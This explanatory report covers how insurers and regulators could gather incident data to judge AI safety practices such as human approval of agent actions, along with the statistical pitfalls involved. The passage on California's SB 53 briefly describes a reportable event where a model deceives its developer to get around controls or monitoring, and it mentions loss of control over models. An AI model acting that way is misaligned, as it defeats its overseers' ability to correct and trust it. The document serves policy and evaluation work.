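Insurers record each claim under the policy that pays it, and one kind of AI failure can lead to claims under several policies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes four scenarios from the insurer AXA XL: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach involving AI, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. AXA XL says each involves different policies but doesn't specify which. Insurers often can't tell that a claim involved AI, partly because employees use public chatbots without telling their managers and ordinary office software now has built-in AI features. Even when the facts are known, the label may be arguable, since a privacy violation by a facial recognition tool could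 count as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both.

Allianz is building a framework to code claims by cause across all its lines of business. The framework would be most useful if handlers also recorded how many people or products one failure affected. In Lyons's example, a miscalibrated vision system passes an entire run of defective goods, which could lead to thousands of identical claims. An insurer that counted each claim separately would learn the size of the loss, but all the claims would be evidence of only one failure of one safeguard.

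Claims also take years to arrive. Trout and colleagues point out that an AI agent may appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. If a bookkeeping agent misfiles a client's invoices in January, the client may find out at the next audit, sue a year later and settle the year after that. Many such cases settle out of court, so the public may not learn what went wrong or what it cost.

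The reporting delay can make an ineffective practice appear to reduce claims. Suppose 1,000 firms without a practice had cover in 2024 and 1,000 firms with it had cover in 2026, and that each group will eventually make 30 claims. By the end of 2026, the insurer might have heard about 27 of the first group's claims but only 9 of the second group's, so the relative risk would appear to be 0.33 instead of 1. Comparing both groups over the same months removes most of this error, but some would remain if the practice changed how quickly firms notice losses, as logging probably does.

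### What the law requires firms to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, July 2025) found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI only in China and the European Union. California and New York have since passed their own. Sidhu and colleagues compare the EU and American definitions, which differ mainly in how much harm has to occur before a firm must report.

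| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | Does it record safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National regulators | Only through the provider's follow-up investigation |
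| EU general-purpose AI code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious security breaches such as theft of model weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Yes, including safeguards that failed or that someone got around |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the public gets only anonymised summaries | No separate field |
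| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same definition as California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No separate field |

California's definition covers four kinds of event. Three involve harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Developers must report this fourth kind even if nobody is harmed, a rare case of a legal duty to report a near miss. New York's legislature originally set a much higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but amended the act in 2026 to adopt California's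 definition.

Some of these duties have not started. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 73 will yield few reports until those rules apply. The duty on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California's law took effect in January 2026, but the state's first public summary is not due until 2027.

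The EU code requires the most useful information. Developers must describe the outputs that contributed to the harm, the inputs that led to those outputs and any safeguard that failed, and must include related near misses that their monitoring has found. But Trout and colleagues note that much of what firms report in Europe will be available only to regulators. A California report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

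None of the four would cover the hypothetical shop whose agent made 104 wrongful refunds. The shop is not a frontier developer, its agent is not a high-risk system, and the refunds cost too little. The four also leave out most failures at deployers, which are the ones frequent enough to study. As with public databases, it is hard to use these reports to judge practices that limit severity, because a firm does not have to report an injury that a safeguard kept minor.

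### Why firms keep incidents to themselves

Outside these laws, reporting is mostly a business decision. A firm that cares only about money will claim on its insurance when

loss − deductible > expected cost of reporting

The deductible is the part of any loss that the firm pays itself. Suppose a firm with a $25,000 deductible loses $60,000, so the insurer would pay $35,000. The firm expects its premium to rise by $10,000 a year for three years if it reports the loss. Its lawyers also think that a written account of the failure would add a 2 percent chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $20,000. Reporting would cost $50,000 in total and recover only $35,000, so the firm doesn't report the loss. On these figures, it would claim only for losses above $75,000.

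That threshold can make a study of claims misleading. If a spending limit on agents reduces a typical loss from $100,000 to $60,000, the claims stop although the incidents continue. Researchers would wrongly conclude that the limit prevented every incident, when it only made each one less expensive. Insurers pay nothing for a near miss, so the firm has only the burden of reporting it. Trout and colleagues doubt that any amount of persuasion will get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations.

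Firms that look hardest for failures have the most to lose by reporting them. Suppose two firms each make 50 harmful errors in a year, and one finds 40 of them while the other finds five. If both report everything they find, the more careful firm looks eight times as dangerous. If an insurer raised premiums based on reported errors, that firm would pay more because it monitored more closely. The insurer could avoid this by having an outsider check the same number of randomly chosen outputs at each firm.

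Lawyers are another obstacle to sharing incident data, and the best evidence for this comes from cybersecurity. In American courts, a company can often withhold documents that its lawyers commissioned in preparation for a lawsuit. So after a breach, the company's lawyers, rather than its security team, often hire the outside investigators. This does not always keep the findings private. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers suing over a data breach, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway.

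For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, restrict who inside the company can see the findings, and sometimes ask for no written report at all. As a result, the company's own security staff may never learn exactly how the attacker got in, and its insurer may not learn which control failed. Interviews cannot establish how common each tactic is, but companies clearly have an incentive to avoid creating evidence that could be used against them, and this applies equally to AI. A written finding that an agent's approval step had been off for a month is what a researcher most needs, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use it against the company in court.

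Insurers do not always encourage firms to disclose incidents. An insurer that has to pay for a customer's lawsuit also benefits when little about the incident is on record, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information.

A firm's strongest reason to report an incident is usually money, because an insurer won't pay for a loss it hasn't heard about. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Lawyers may resist, since giving the report to an outsider could make it harder to keep from a court. They might resist less if the insurer asked only for the date, the model version, and whether each safeguard was running, because legal privilege protects advice and documents but not the underlying facts.

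Fines give firms a reason to obey a reporting law, and immunity can remove some of their reasons to withhold incidents. Shared learning is a weaker motive, because a firm benefits from other firms' reports whether or not it files its own, and its own reports mostly help its competitors.

### Three ways to pool confidential records

Pilots, insurers and anaesthetists have each found a way around some of these problems.

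Aviation's scheme protects the person who reports. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but only that airline's own pilots were warned. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. A pilot sends an account with a name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts can call with questions. They then return the strip and remove identifying details before adding the account to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover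 crimes or accidents.

Trout and colleagues describe ASRS and similar schemes as highly effective at improving safety. ASRS is good at revealing hazards because pilots can explain what confused them about a chart or clearance. But NASA itself warns that the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs.

Seven large cyber insurers, including AIG, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to pool their data. In principle, it could hold data that ASRS lacks, because insurers know about customers without losses as well as those with them. But it serves its members, and outsiders have learned little from it about which controls work. Pain and Romanosky found in 2026 that insurers still struggled to distinguish customers by risk, so pooling has not yet solved the problem for the industry as a whole.

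According to Trout and colleagues, an exemption from American antitrust law lets insurers pool claims data, but competition discourages them from doing so, since each hopes its own records will give it an edge in pricing. They argue that this edge won't last in AI, where the technology changes so fast that old losses soon stop predicting new ones. That should make insurers more willing to share, but the same rapid change makes the shared records less useful.

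The American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project in the mid-1980s, when malpractice insurance was expensive and hard to get. Practising anaesthetists visited liability insurers and read the files of closed claims, which contained medical records, witness statements, expert opinions and the amount paid. For each claim, they filled in a standard form covering the patient, the procedure, the monitors in use, the sequence of events, the injury and whether the care had been adequate. They reviewed only closed claims so that the review could not affect the outcome.

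Caplan and colleagues (1990), in *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia*, analysed 1,541 of these claims. Breathing problems caused 34 percent of them, and most of those patients died or suffered brain damage. The reviewers judged that better monitoring, chiefly with pulse oximeters and capnographs, would have prevented 72 percent of the breathing cases. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether a breathing tube has gone into the windpipe or, dangerously, into the gullet. Around 1990 the society added both devices to its standards.

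| | ASRS | CyberAcuView | Closed Claims Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the records | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff | Member insurers | Liability insurers |
| What they supply | Accounts of hazards and near misses | Cyber insurance data | Complete files on closed claims |
| Why they take part | Confidentiality and protection from penalties | Access to the pooled results | Fewer and cheaper claims |
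| Who can use the results | Anyone | Mainly members | Anyone, through published studies |
| What is missing | How often each problem occurs | Evidence that outsiders can check | Operations that led to no claim |

### How much of the fall in anaesthesia deaths was due to the project

Advocates of pooled data often cite anaesthesia, where deaths are said to have fallen at least tenfold. *To Err Is Human* (1999), a report by the American Institute of Medicine, put the rate at two deaths per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s and about one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s, which would be a fall of at least fortyfold. Other researchers doubt the figures. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia Safety*, found about one anaesthesia-related death per 13,000 anaesthetics in more recent hospital data and argued that the dramatic fall might be a myth. The measured rate depends heavily on which deaths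 a reviewer attributes to the anaesthetic rather than to the patient's illness or the surgery.

Even if deaths did fall tenfold, the project can explain only part of the fall. Harvard's hospitals and the society had both adopted monitoring standards by 1986, before the project published its main findings. Drugs, training and anaesthetic machines also improved over the same years. *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (Cheney et al., 2006), which used the project's own data, found that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell steadily from 1975 to 2000, and that the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitors. However, breathing problems accounted for a smaller share of those severe claims after the monitors arrived, as one would expect if the monitors worked.

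The 72 percent figure is also weaker than it looks, because the reviewers knew how each case had ended. In a later experiment, members of the same team gave anaesthetists matched case histories that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

*Randomized Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry in 20,802 Patients* (Moller and colleagues, 1993) reports a Danish trial in which staff with oximeters noticed low oxygen far more often, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications or deaths. The trial was much too small to test whether oximeters prevent deaths from anaesthesia, because at a rate of one such death per 10,000 patients, each group would have had about one.

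The project's best-supported achievement was identifying a common and probably preventable cause of patient deaths. It didn't need a comparison group because specialists understood how the injury happened and had a device that detected it early. Once AI insurers have a few hundred closed claims, they could use the same method, with engineers in place of anaesthetists, and would probably find practices worth testing. To measure how well those practices work, they would still need records of similar deployments without losses.

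### Mandatory disclosure and confidential reporting

The argument for mandatory reporting is that firms bear the burden of reporting while others get most of the benefit, so a voluntary scheme mainly collects reports from firms with little to hide. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents. They point to cybersecurity, where American breach-notification laws and stock-market rules should give insurers more of the data they need. A mandate also lets outsiders notice which firms have failed to report. Its weakness is that a company facing a fine for staying quiet and a lawsuit for saying too much will have its lawyers draft a report that is accurate but short and not very informative.

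Voluntary schemes can collect fuller accounts, including near misses, and they sometimes capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, whose system for them is largely voluntary. Reports of these collisions are unusually easy to collect because airlines aren't blamed for them, and a mechanic or airport worker may report one if the pilot doesn't. Immunity would also do less for an AI company than for a pilot. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take, but an AI company fears its customers and their lawyers, who aren't bound by a regulator's promise.

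Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, because people stop volunteering information that might lead to a fine. They suggest keeping the two separate. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a two-track incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on ASRS. Trout and colleagues also want a voluntary, anonymised database alongside their mandate. It seems right to require reports of severe harm, which is hard to hide and matters most to the public, and to accept confidential reports of near misses, which firms would otherwise keep to themselves.

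Either kind of report should include which safeguards were running and how much the firm was using the system. Trout and colleagues omit both from their preliminary list of what an incident database should record, which covers the model, the harm, the estimated loss, the causes and any forensic logs. Firms without incidents would have to supply both items as well. Workers' compensation insurers already collect payroll figures from every customer, whether or not any staff were injured. Similarly, a regulator or insurer could ask deployers each quarter for the number of actions their agents took and the share that a person approved.

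## Separating a practice's effect from other causes

With figures like these from every deployer, an analyst could compare AI deployments that have a safety practice with those that do not. However, the two groups' recorded losses and incidents may differ for reasons unrelated to the practice. Adopters may run riskier systems or be better managed. Some will have adopted the practice because of an incident, and some will notice more of what goes wrong. The best remedy is to assign the practice at random, which firms that deploy AI agents could do more easily than firms buying security controls.

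### A figure without a comparison group

According to IBM (2025), 97 percent of organisations that had a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper AI access controls, such as permissions tied to a person's role. The Ponemon Institute conducts the yearly study, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. IBM sells access-control products, so it benefits if readers think they need more of them. All 600 organisations in the study had suffered a data breach, but only 13 percent, about 78, said it involved their AI, so the 97 percent describes about 76 organisations.

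IBM's announcement adds that ungoverned systems are "more likely to be breached". The 97 percent figure cannot support this without the share of firms lacking the controls among those that had no such breach, and At-Bay's figures on Akira's victims have the same limitation. If 40 percent of all firms using AI had the controls, the risk of a breach was about 95 percent lower with them, but if only 3 percent had them, the risk was the same with or without them.

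The 2026 edition provides part of the missing comparison. IBM (2026) reports on 602 organisations, again all breached. Of those with an AI-related breach, 92 percent lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which also says that 40 percent of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full report, puts the share with an AI-related breach at 21 percent. Together these percentages imply roughly the following:

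| | With AI access controls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 241 | 361 |
| AI-related breaches | 10 | 116 |
| Share breached through their AI | 4% | 32% |

The relative risk is 0.13, a bigger difference than Marsh McLennan found for any security control. But the 92 percent refers to "proper" controls and the 40 percent to any use of controls, and people whose AI has been breached are likely to decide that their controls were not proper. If 40 of the 116 organisations had some controls but judged them not proper, the breach rate would be 21 percent in both groups. All the comparison organisations had also suffered some other kind of breach, so they may not resemble firms in general.

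A similar figure for multi-factor authentication (MFA) shows how easily such numbers can be misread. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 503 ransomware victims whose attackers had used compromised credentials, and 97 percent of them had MFA in some form. By IBM's reasoning, this would mean that MFA makes firms more likely to be attacked. Sophos, which sells security services, more sensibly concludes that many victims probably had gaps in their MFA and that attackers can get around it. A Sophos web article about the survey, *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), reports that the company's own investigators found MFA missing where it mattered in 59 percent of 661 cases. Both findings can be true, because firms often roll out MFA unevenly.

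### Confounding

A comparison can be misleading if the comparison group differs from the adopters in some way that affects harm. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployments of AI agents, and half of them require a person's approval for important actions. Some of the agents might do low-stakes work, such as booking meeting rooms, and others high-stakes work, such as paying suppliers.

| Deployments with an incident | Without approval | With approval | Relative risk |
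|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 0.5 |
| High stakes | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 160 of 4,000 (4%) | 0.5 |
| All | 120 of 5,000 (2.4%) | 165 of 5,000 (3.3%) | 1.38 |

Approval halves the incident rate in both high-stakes and low-stakes deployments, yet deployments with approval have a higher incident rate overall. This is because firms mostly require approval where the stakes are high. High-stakes agents make up 80 percent of the deployments with approval and only 20 percent of those without it, and without approval their incident rate is eight times that of low-stakes agents. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

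The insurer can correct for the difference in stakes by applying the incident rates with and without approval to the same mix of deployments. It covers 5,000 low-stakes and 5,000 high-stakes deployments. If none of them had approval, it would expect 450 incidents, 50 at low stakes and 400 at high stakes. If all of them had approval, it would expect 225, with 25 at low stakes and 200 at high stakes, which gives the correct relative risk of 0.5. The insurer should not also adjust for anything that approval changes, such as how many payments the firm later had to reverse, because that would remove part of the effect it wants to measure.

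Confounding can hide a practice's real benefit, but it can also create a false one. Cyentia Institute's *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1* analysed 1,288 ransomware cases investigated by the response firm Arete. Victims with multi-factor authentication (MFA) paid the ransom in 69 percent of cases and victims without it in 81 percent, as Woods and Seymour report in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*. MFA cannot decrypt files, so Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with MFA had more mature security overall, which also helped them recover. MFA may have kept some intruders away from the backups, but more mature security probably accounts for most of the gap.

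An analyst can test for other causes by checking whether a practice is associated with an outcome it should not affect. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) contains an unintended example. It examined 30 factors one at a time, as Marsh McLennan did with security controls, and found that 21 were associated with lower breach costs. One was the use of quantum security tools, which protect data against future quantum computers. Breaches at firms with these tools cost about $197,000 less than average, compared with $168,000 less at firms with software that monitors laptops and servers for attacks. No attacker is known to have had a quantum computer that could break encryption, so the quantum security tools can hardly have reduced breach costs. Firms that buy them probably spend heavily on security in general, which may also account for much of the apparent saving from the other 20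 factors.

The same test would work for AI. Requiring approval for an agent's payments should not affect how often the firm's separate marketing chatbot makes false claims. If firms with payment approval also have fewer false claims, they are probably better run, and payment approval is probably not the only reason for their lower rate of wrong payments.

A formula from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggests another test. They divide expected loss into three parts:

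expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average severity

Human approval should mainly reduce the share of failures that cause harm. In Srivastava and Sah's invented example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 applications a month and fails on 30 of them. With little human oversight, 85 percent of the failures cause harm, or 25.5 a month. With human review, 15 percent do, or 4.5 a month. The example assumes that the AI system fails equally often in both cases. With real data, an analyst could check this by comparing failure rates before human review at firms with and without approval. If the AI systems at firms with approval already fail less often, some of the difference in harm has another cause.

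### Reverse causation

Firms often tighten their security after an attack, so a later survey will find good security at firms that have been attacked. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. They matched each of 102 American organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with another of similar size in the same detailed industry category. They used a commercial database to count how many of 12 categories of security product, such as firewalls and antivirus software, each organisation had before and after the attacks.

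| Average number of categories | 2018 | 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked organisations | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.44 |
| Matched organisations | 2.01 | 3.59 | 1.58 |

In 2018, before the attacks, the two groups had nearly the same number of kinds of protection. The attacked organisations then added 0.86 more kinds than the others, a statistically significant difference, and by 2022 they had 20 percent more. An analyst with only the 2022 data would not see that the groups started out nearly the same, and might conclude that security products don't work. The database classified products differently in the two years, but this affected both groups. Some of the matched organisations may have had attacks they never disclosed, in which case the true difference is probably larger.

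The 2018 figures are also the right ones for testing whether security products had prevented attacks, and they show little sign of it. But a count of product categories does not measure how well anyone used the products, and a comparison of 102 pairs would detect only a large effect.

AI deployers will create the same problem. If a firm introduces human approval in June because of a wrong payment in May, an annual survey will record it as having both human approval and an incident. An analyst who knows both dates can count the May incident in the months without approval.

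### A directive as a natural experiment

Many surveys don't record when firms adopted their controls. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023), Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to address this problem using an official Israeli survey from 2020 and 2021. They studied 993 firms that knew of cybersecurity guidance the government had issued in June 2017. Each firm reported which of 20 controls it had and whether it had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, each additional control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. Gandal and colleagues attribute this to firms adding controls after an attack or because they were attractive targets.

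To estimate the effect of the controls themselves, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that changes how many controls firms have but has no other connection with incidents. A lottery for free security controls would be ideal. Any difference in incidents between winners and losers would have to come from the controls, so dividing it by the difference in the number of controls would give the effect per control. The researchers instead used whether a firm said it had fully implemented the government's guidance.

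| | Fully implemented (384 firms) | Partly or not at all (609 firms) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with an incident | 42% | 49% | −7 points |
| Average number of controls | 15.8 | 14.7 | +1.1 |

effect of one control = −7 ÷ 1.1 = about −6.4 percentage points

After the same adjustments as before, the estimate changed from positive to negative, at −4.7 points per control, but the margin of error runs from about 10 points fewer incidents to one point more. In a separate calculation for large firms that sold online and used cloud services, having all six of the most basic controls lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent.

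The main weakness is that firms chose whether to follow the guidance. Gandal and colleagues treat following it as a sign of vigilance and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the controls a firm adopts. That seems unlikely, because a vigilant firm probably also configures its controls better and responds to alerts faster. If those habits prevented incidents at 3 percent of firms, the extra controls would account for only 4 of the 7 points, or 3.6 points per control. If the habits accounted for all 7 points, the extra controls would have had no effect.

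One comparison in the paper strengthens this worry. Among firms with all six basic controls, 47 percent of those that had followed the guidance had an incident, compared with 65 percent of those that had not. If vigilance worked only through having these controls, the two rates should be closer. Gandal and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, since firms that ignored the guidance may have added the controls only after an attack. That is plausible, but greater vigilance among firms that followed the guidance would produce the same gap. Gandal and colleagues also acknowledge that some firms may have followed the guidance because of an attack, which would make controls look less effective than they are. Vigilance would make controls look more effective, and the survey data are not enough to determine which error is larger.

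A better instrument for AI would be closer to a lottery. For example, a company that sells AI agents might switch on human approval by default for everyone who signs up after 1 March. Customers who joined in late February and early March would be similar, but more of the later group would have human approval switched on. The analyst would have to check that the company changed nothing else on that date.

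### Detection bias

The Israeli survey counted any attack that a firm's security staff had to handle, including failed attempts, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled one reported harm. Some of the extra incidents at firms with more controls may therefore have been attacks that other firms failed to notice.

The size of this distortion depends on how much the practice improves detection:

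recorded relative risk = true relative risk × (share detected with the practice ÷ share detected without it)

In the earlier example of logging what staff enter into AI tools, misuse fell by 30 percent but the detection rate doubled. The recorded relative risk was therefore 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which made an effective practice look harmful. Similarly, the pulse oximeters in the Danish trial detected more cases of low oxygen but did not cause them.

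Detection also changes over time. In IBM's 2025 study, organisations' own security teams found 50 percent of the breaches, up from 42 percent a year earlier. In the same study, 11 percent of organisations could not say whether they had had an incident involving AI tools staff used without permission. Emerging Europe reports that the share with such incidents rose from 20 percent in the 2025 study to 43 percent in 2026. Staff may be using more unapproved tools, but firms may also be looking harder for them, and each study covers different organisations.

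One solution is to count only harms that would come to light even without monitoring, such as payments that suppliers dispute. A firm can also start monitoring several months before it introduces another practice, so that it detects errors equally well before and after the change.

### Which study designs are most convincing

Analysts could use any of four designs to study AI deployers, listed here from weakest to strongest:

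| Design | What the analyst compares | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment and matching | Similar deployments with and without the practice | Differences that nobody recorded |
| Before and after, with a comparison group | The change at adopters and the change at similar firms | Adoption after an unusually bad period |
| Staggered rollout | Sites that have the practice and sites still waiting for it | A rollout that starts with the riskiest sites |
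| Random assignment | Groups that differ only by chance | Staff who ignore the practice, or effects that spread between groups |

Reconstructing a single accident provides weaker evidence than any of these methods. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah calculate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83 percent. But this figure depends on their assumption that only 15 percent of failures would have caused harm under such oversight, so it is not evidence that oversight works.

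**Adjustment and matching** require the least cooperation from firms. Hajizada and colleagues matched on industry and size, but a study of AI deployments would also need to match on the task, the model version and the agent's permissions. Even then, one firm may have better engineers than another, and insurers' forms are unlikely to record that difference.

A before-and-after comparison removes differences between firms that stay constant, such as a firm's long-standing carefulness. The hypothetical shop that began requiring approval for refunds in April saw wrongful refunds fall from 1.5 to 1 per 1,000 requests. If similar shops without approval went from 1.5 to 1.2 over the same months, perhaps because fewer fraudsters were active, the analyst should credit approval with only 0.2 of the 0.5 drop. This comparison can still mislead if shops add approval after an unusually bad quarter, because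 they would probably have improved anyway. The analyst should therefore check that both groups followed similar trends for several quarters beforehand.

In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the practice, which makes firms more willing to take part. Srivastava and Sah suggest using differences in when governments begin to require human oversight. Insurers could also stagger adoption by requiring a practice at each customer's next renewal. Customers renewing in January would adopt it before those renewing in December, and renewal dates probably have little to do with how risky an AI agent is. A firm with many branches could do even better by choosing at random the order in which branches adopt the practice.

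A fixed cut-off can also create a fair comparison. If staff must approve refunds over $100, an analyst can compare requests for $95 to $100 with requests for $100 to $105, which should otherwise be similar. This works only if customers don't know the limit, since fraudsters who do would ask for $99. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect on refunds of $1,000. Srivastava and Sah propose using the EU AI Act's risk categories in the same way. That seems less promising, because the categories separate different uses of AI, such as hiring and customer service, rather than similar systems just above and below a cut-off.

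Random assignment is best because it balances the groups on everything, including factors nobody recorded. Woods said that no one wants to be in the control group of a cybersecurity trial, since a firm would have to leave itself unprotected. This is much less of an obstacle with AI agents. A shop without an approval step could send a random half of its refund requests to staff and let the agent decide the rest as before, so no request would get less protection than it does now. A shop with an approval step could test a lower approval limit on a random half of the smaller refunds.

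Such a trial will understate the benefit of review if staff spot a fault in their half of the requests and engineers fix it for both halves. A firm also cannot test something that affects the whole company, such as an incident response plan, by randomising individual requests. Researchers would have to randomise branches or firms instead.

### What a randomised trial found about phishing training

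Cyber insurers often require phishing training, according to SC Media, although earlier studies of it had reached contradictory results. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested it at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. The randomised part of the study tested embedded training, which shows employees who fall for a fake email how to recognise the next one.

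The training reduced phishing rates by just 1.7 percent, according to Witts in *Phishing Training Falls Short*. KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025) reports that some trained employees were slightly less likely than untrained ones to click on a phishing link, while others were more likely. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* also reports no significant relationship between having recently taken the organisation's compulsory annual course and falling for the phishing emails. This is weaker evidence than the randomised part of the study because the comparison depends on when employees took the course.

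Marsh McLennan's 2023 study found 43 percent fewer cyber events at firms that ran phishing tests at least once a year, a much more favourable result than the trial's. The two results are not directly comparable, because the trial counted clicks rather than cyber events and sent fake emails to the untrained employees too. It therefore measured the effect of the lessons but not of the emails, which may make people more careful on their own. Even so, if the lessons barely change what people click on, much of the 43 percent probably comes from other differences between firms that run phishing tests and firms that don't.

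Training may have had so little effect in the trial because most employees spent little time on it. HR Dive reports that about 75 percent spent a minute or less on the training material, and a third closed the page without engaging with it. Studying only the employees who finished would bring confounding back. Suppose the training has no effect, and only the most careful third of employees finish it. Those employees fall for 6 percent of fake emails and the rest fall for 12 percent, so finishing the training appears to halve the risk. Yet the whole group that was offered training falls for 10 percent, the same as the untrained group. Researchers should therefore compare everyone assigned to a practice with everyone who was not. In a trial of human approval, that means including the requests that staff approved without reading.

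One trial at one organisation does not show that all phishing training fails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, describes a 2017 study in which mindfulness-based training made people less susceptible than either conventional training or none. It also describes a 2013 study in which 976 people reacted insecurely to a fake email one week but, after training, not the next. Without a comparison group of similar people who had no training, that number is weak evidence that the training worked. Someone who falls for one fake email in five at random has an 80 percent chance of not falling for the next one, even if the training taught them nothing.

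### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

When nobody can run a trial, an analyst can at least calculate how much confounding it would take to explain a result. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, does this for a relative risk (RR) above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a practice that seems to reduce harm, the analyst first divides 1 by the relative risk. If human approval has a relative risk of 0.5, the RR in the formula is 2 and the E-value is 2 + √2, or 3.41. A hidden factor that multiplied the risk of an incident by 3.41, and was 3.41 times as common among deployments without approval, could just account for the entire result. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. In general, the most that a factor with links of strength *a* and *b* can distort a relative risk is:

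maximum distortion = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Ordinary differences between deployments can be strong enough to explain away a result with an E-value of 3.41. In the table on human approval, high-stakes agents had eight times the incident rate of low-stakes ones and were four times as common where firms required approval. A factor linked that strongly to both incidents and the practice can distort a relative risk by up to 2.9 times. In the table, it raised the relative risk 2.75 times, from 0.5 to 1.38.

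The formula is more useful when the analyst has a particular factor in mind. At-Bay's ratio of 3.7 for ransomware claims at firms running their own VPNs has an E-value of 6.9. Firm size is an obvious candidate, since Coalition's larger customers had five times the claims frequency of its smaller ones. If size mattered as much among At-Bay's customers, it could explain the whole ratio only if large firms were more than 11 times as common among firms with their own VPNs as among the rest. That is unlikely, but size could explain part of the ratio, and several differences together could explain more. Marsh McLennan's result for phishing tests has an E-value of only 2.9, so a much weaker hidden factor could account for it.

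The E-value does not show whether such a factor exists, and it does not account for chance, reverse causation or detection bias. For example, if a monitoring tool prevents no incidents and doubles the share that firms notice, its recorded relative risk will be 2. The E-value will again be 3.41, even though no hidden factor exists and the tool causes no harm.

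## How many incidents a sound conclusion needs

The E-value also doesn't account for chance, which can make a useless practice look effective or hide the benefit of a good one. The hypothetical insurer had 20 claims among 1,000 firms with a precaution and 30 among 1,000 firms without it, a relative risk of 0.67. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.17, so the precaution may prevent more than half of all claims or none.

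### Planning a comparison

An analyst can work out in advance how many deployments a comparison needs. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for comparing two frequencies. For deployments that fail independently of one another, it becomes:

deployments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

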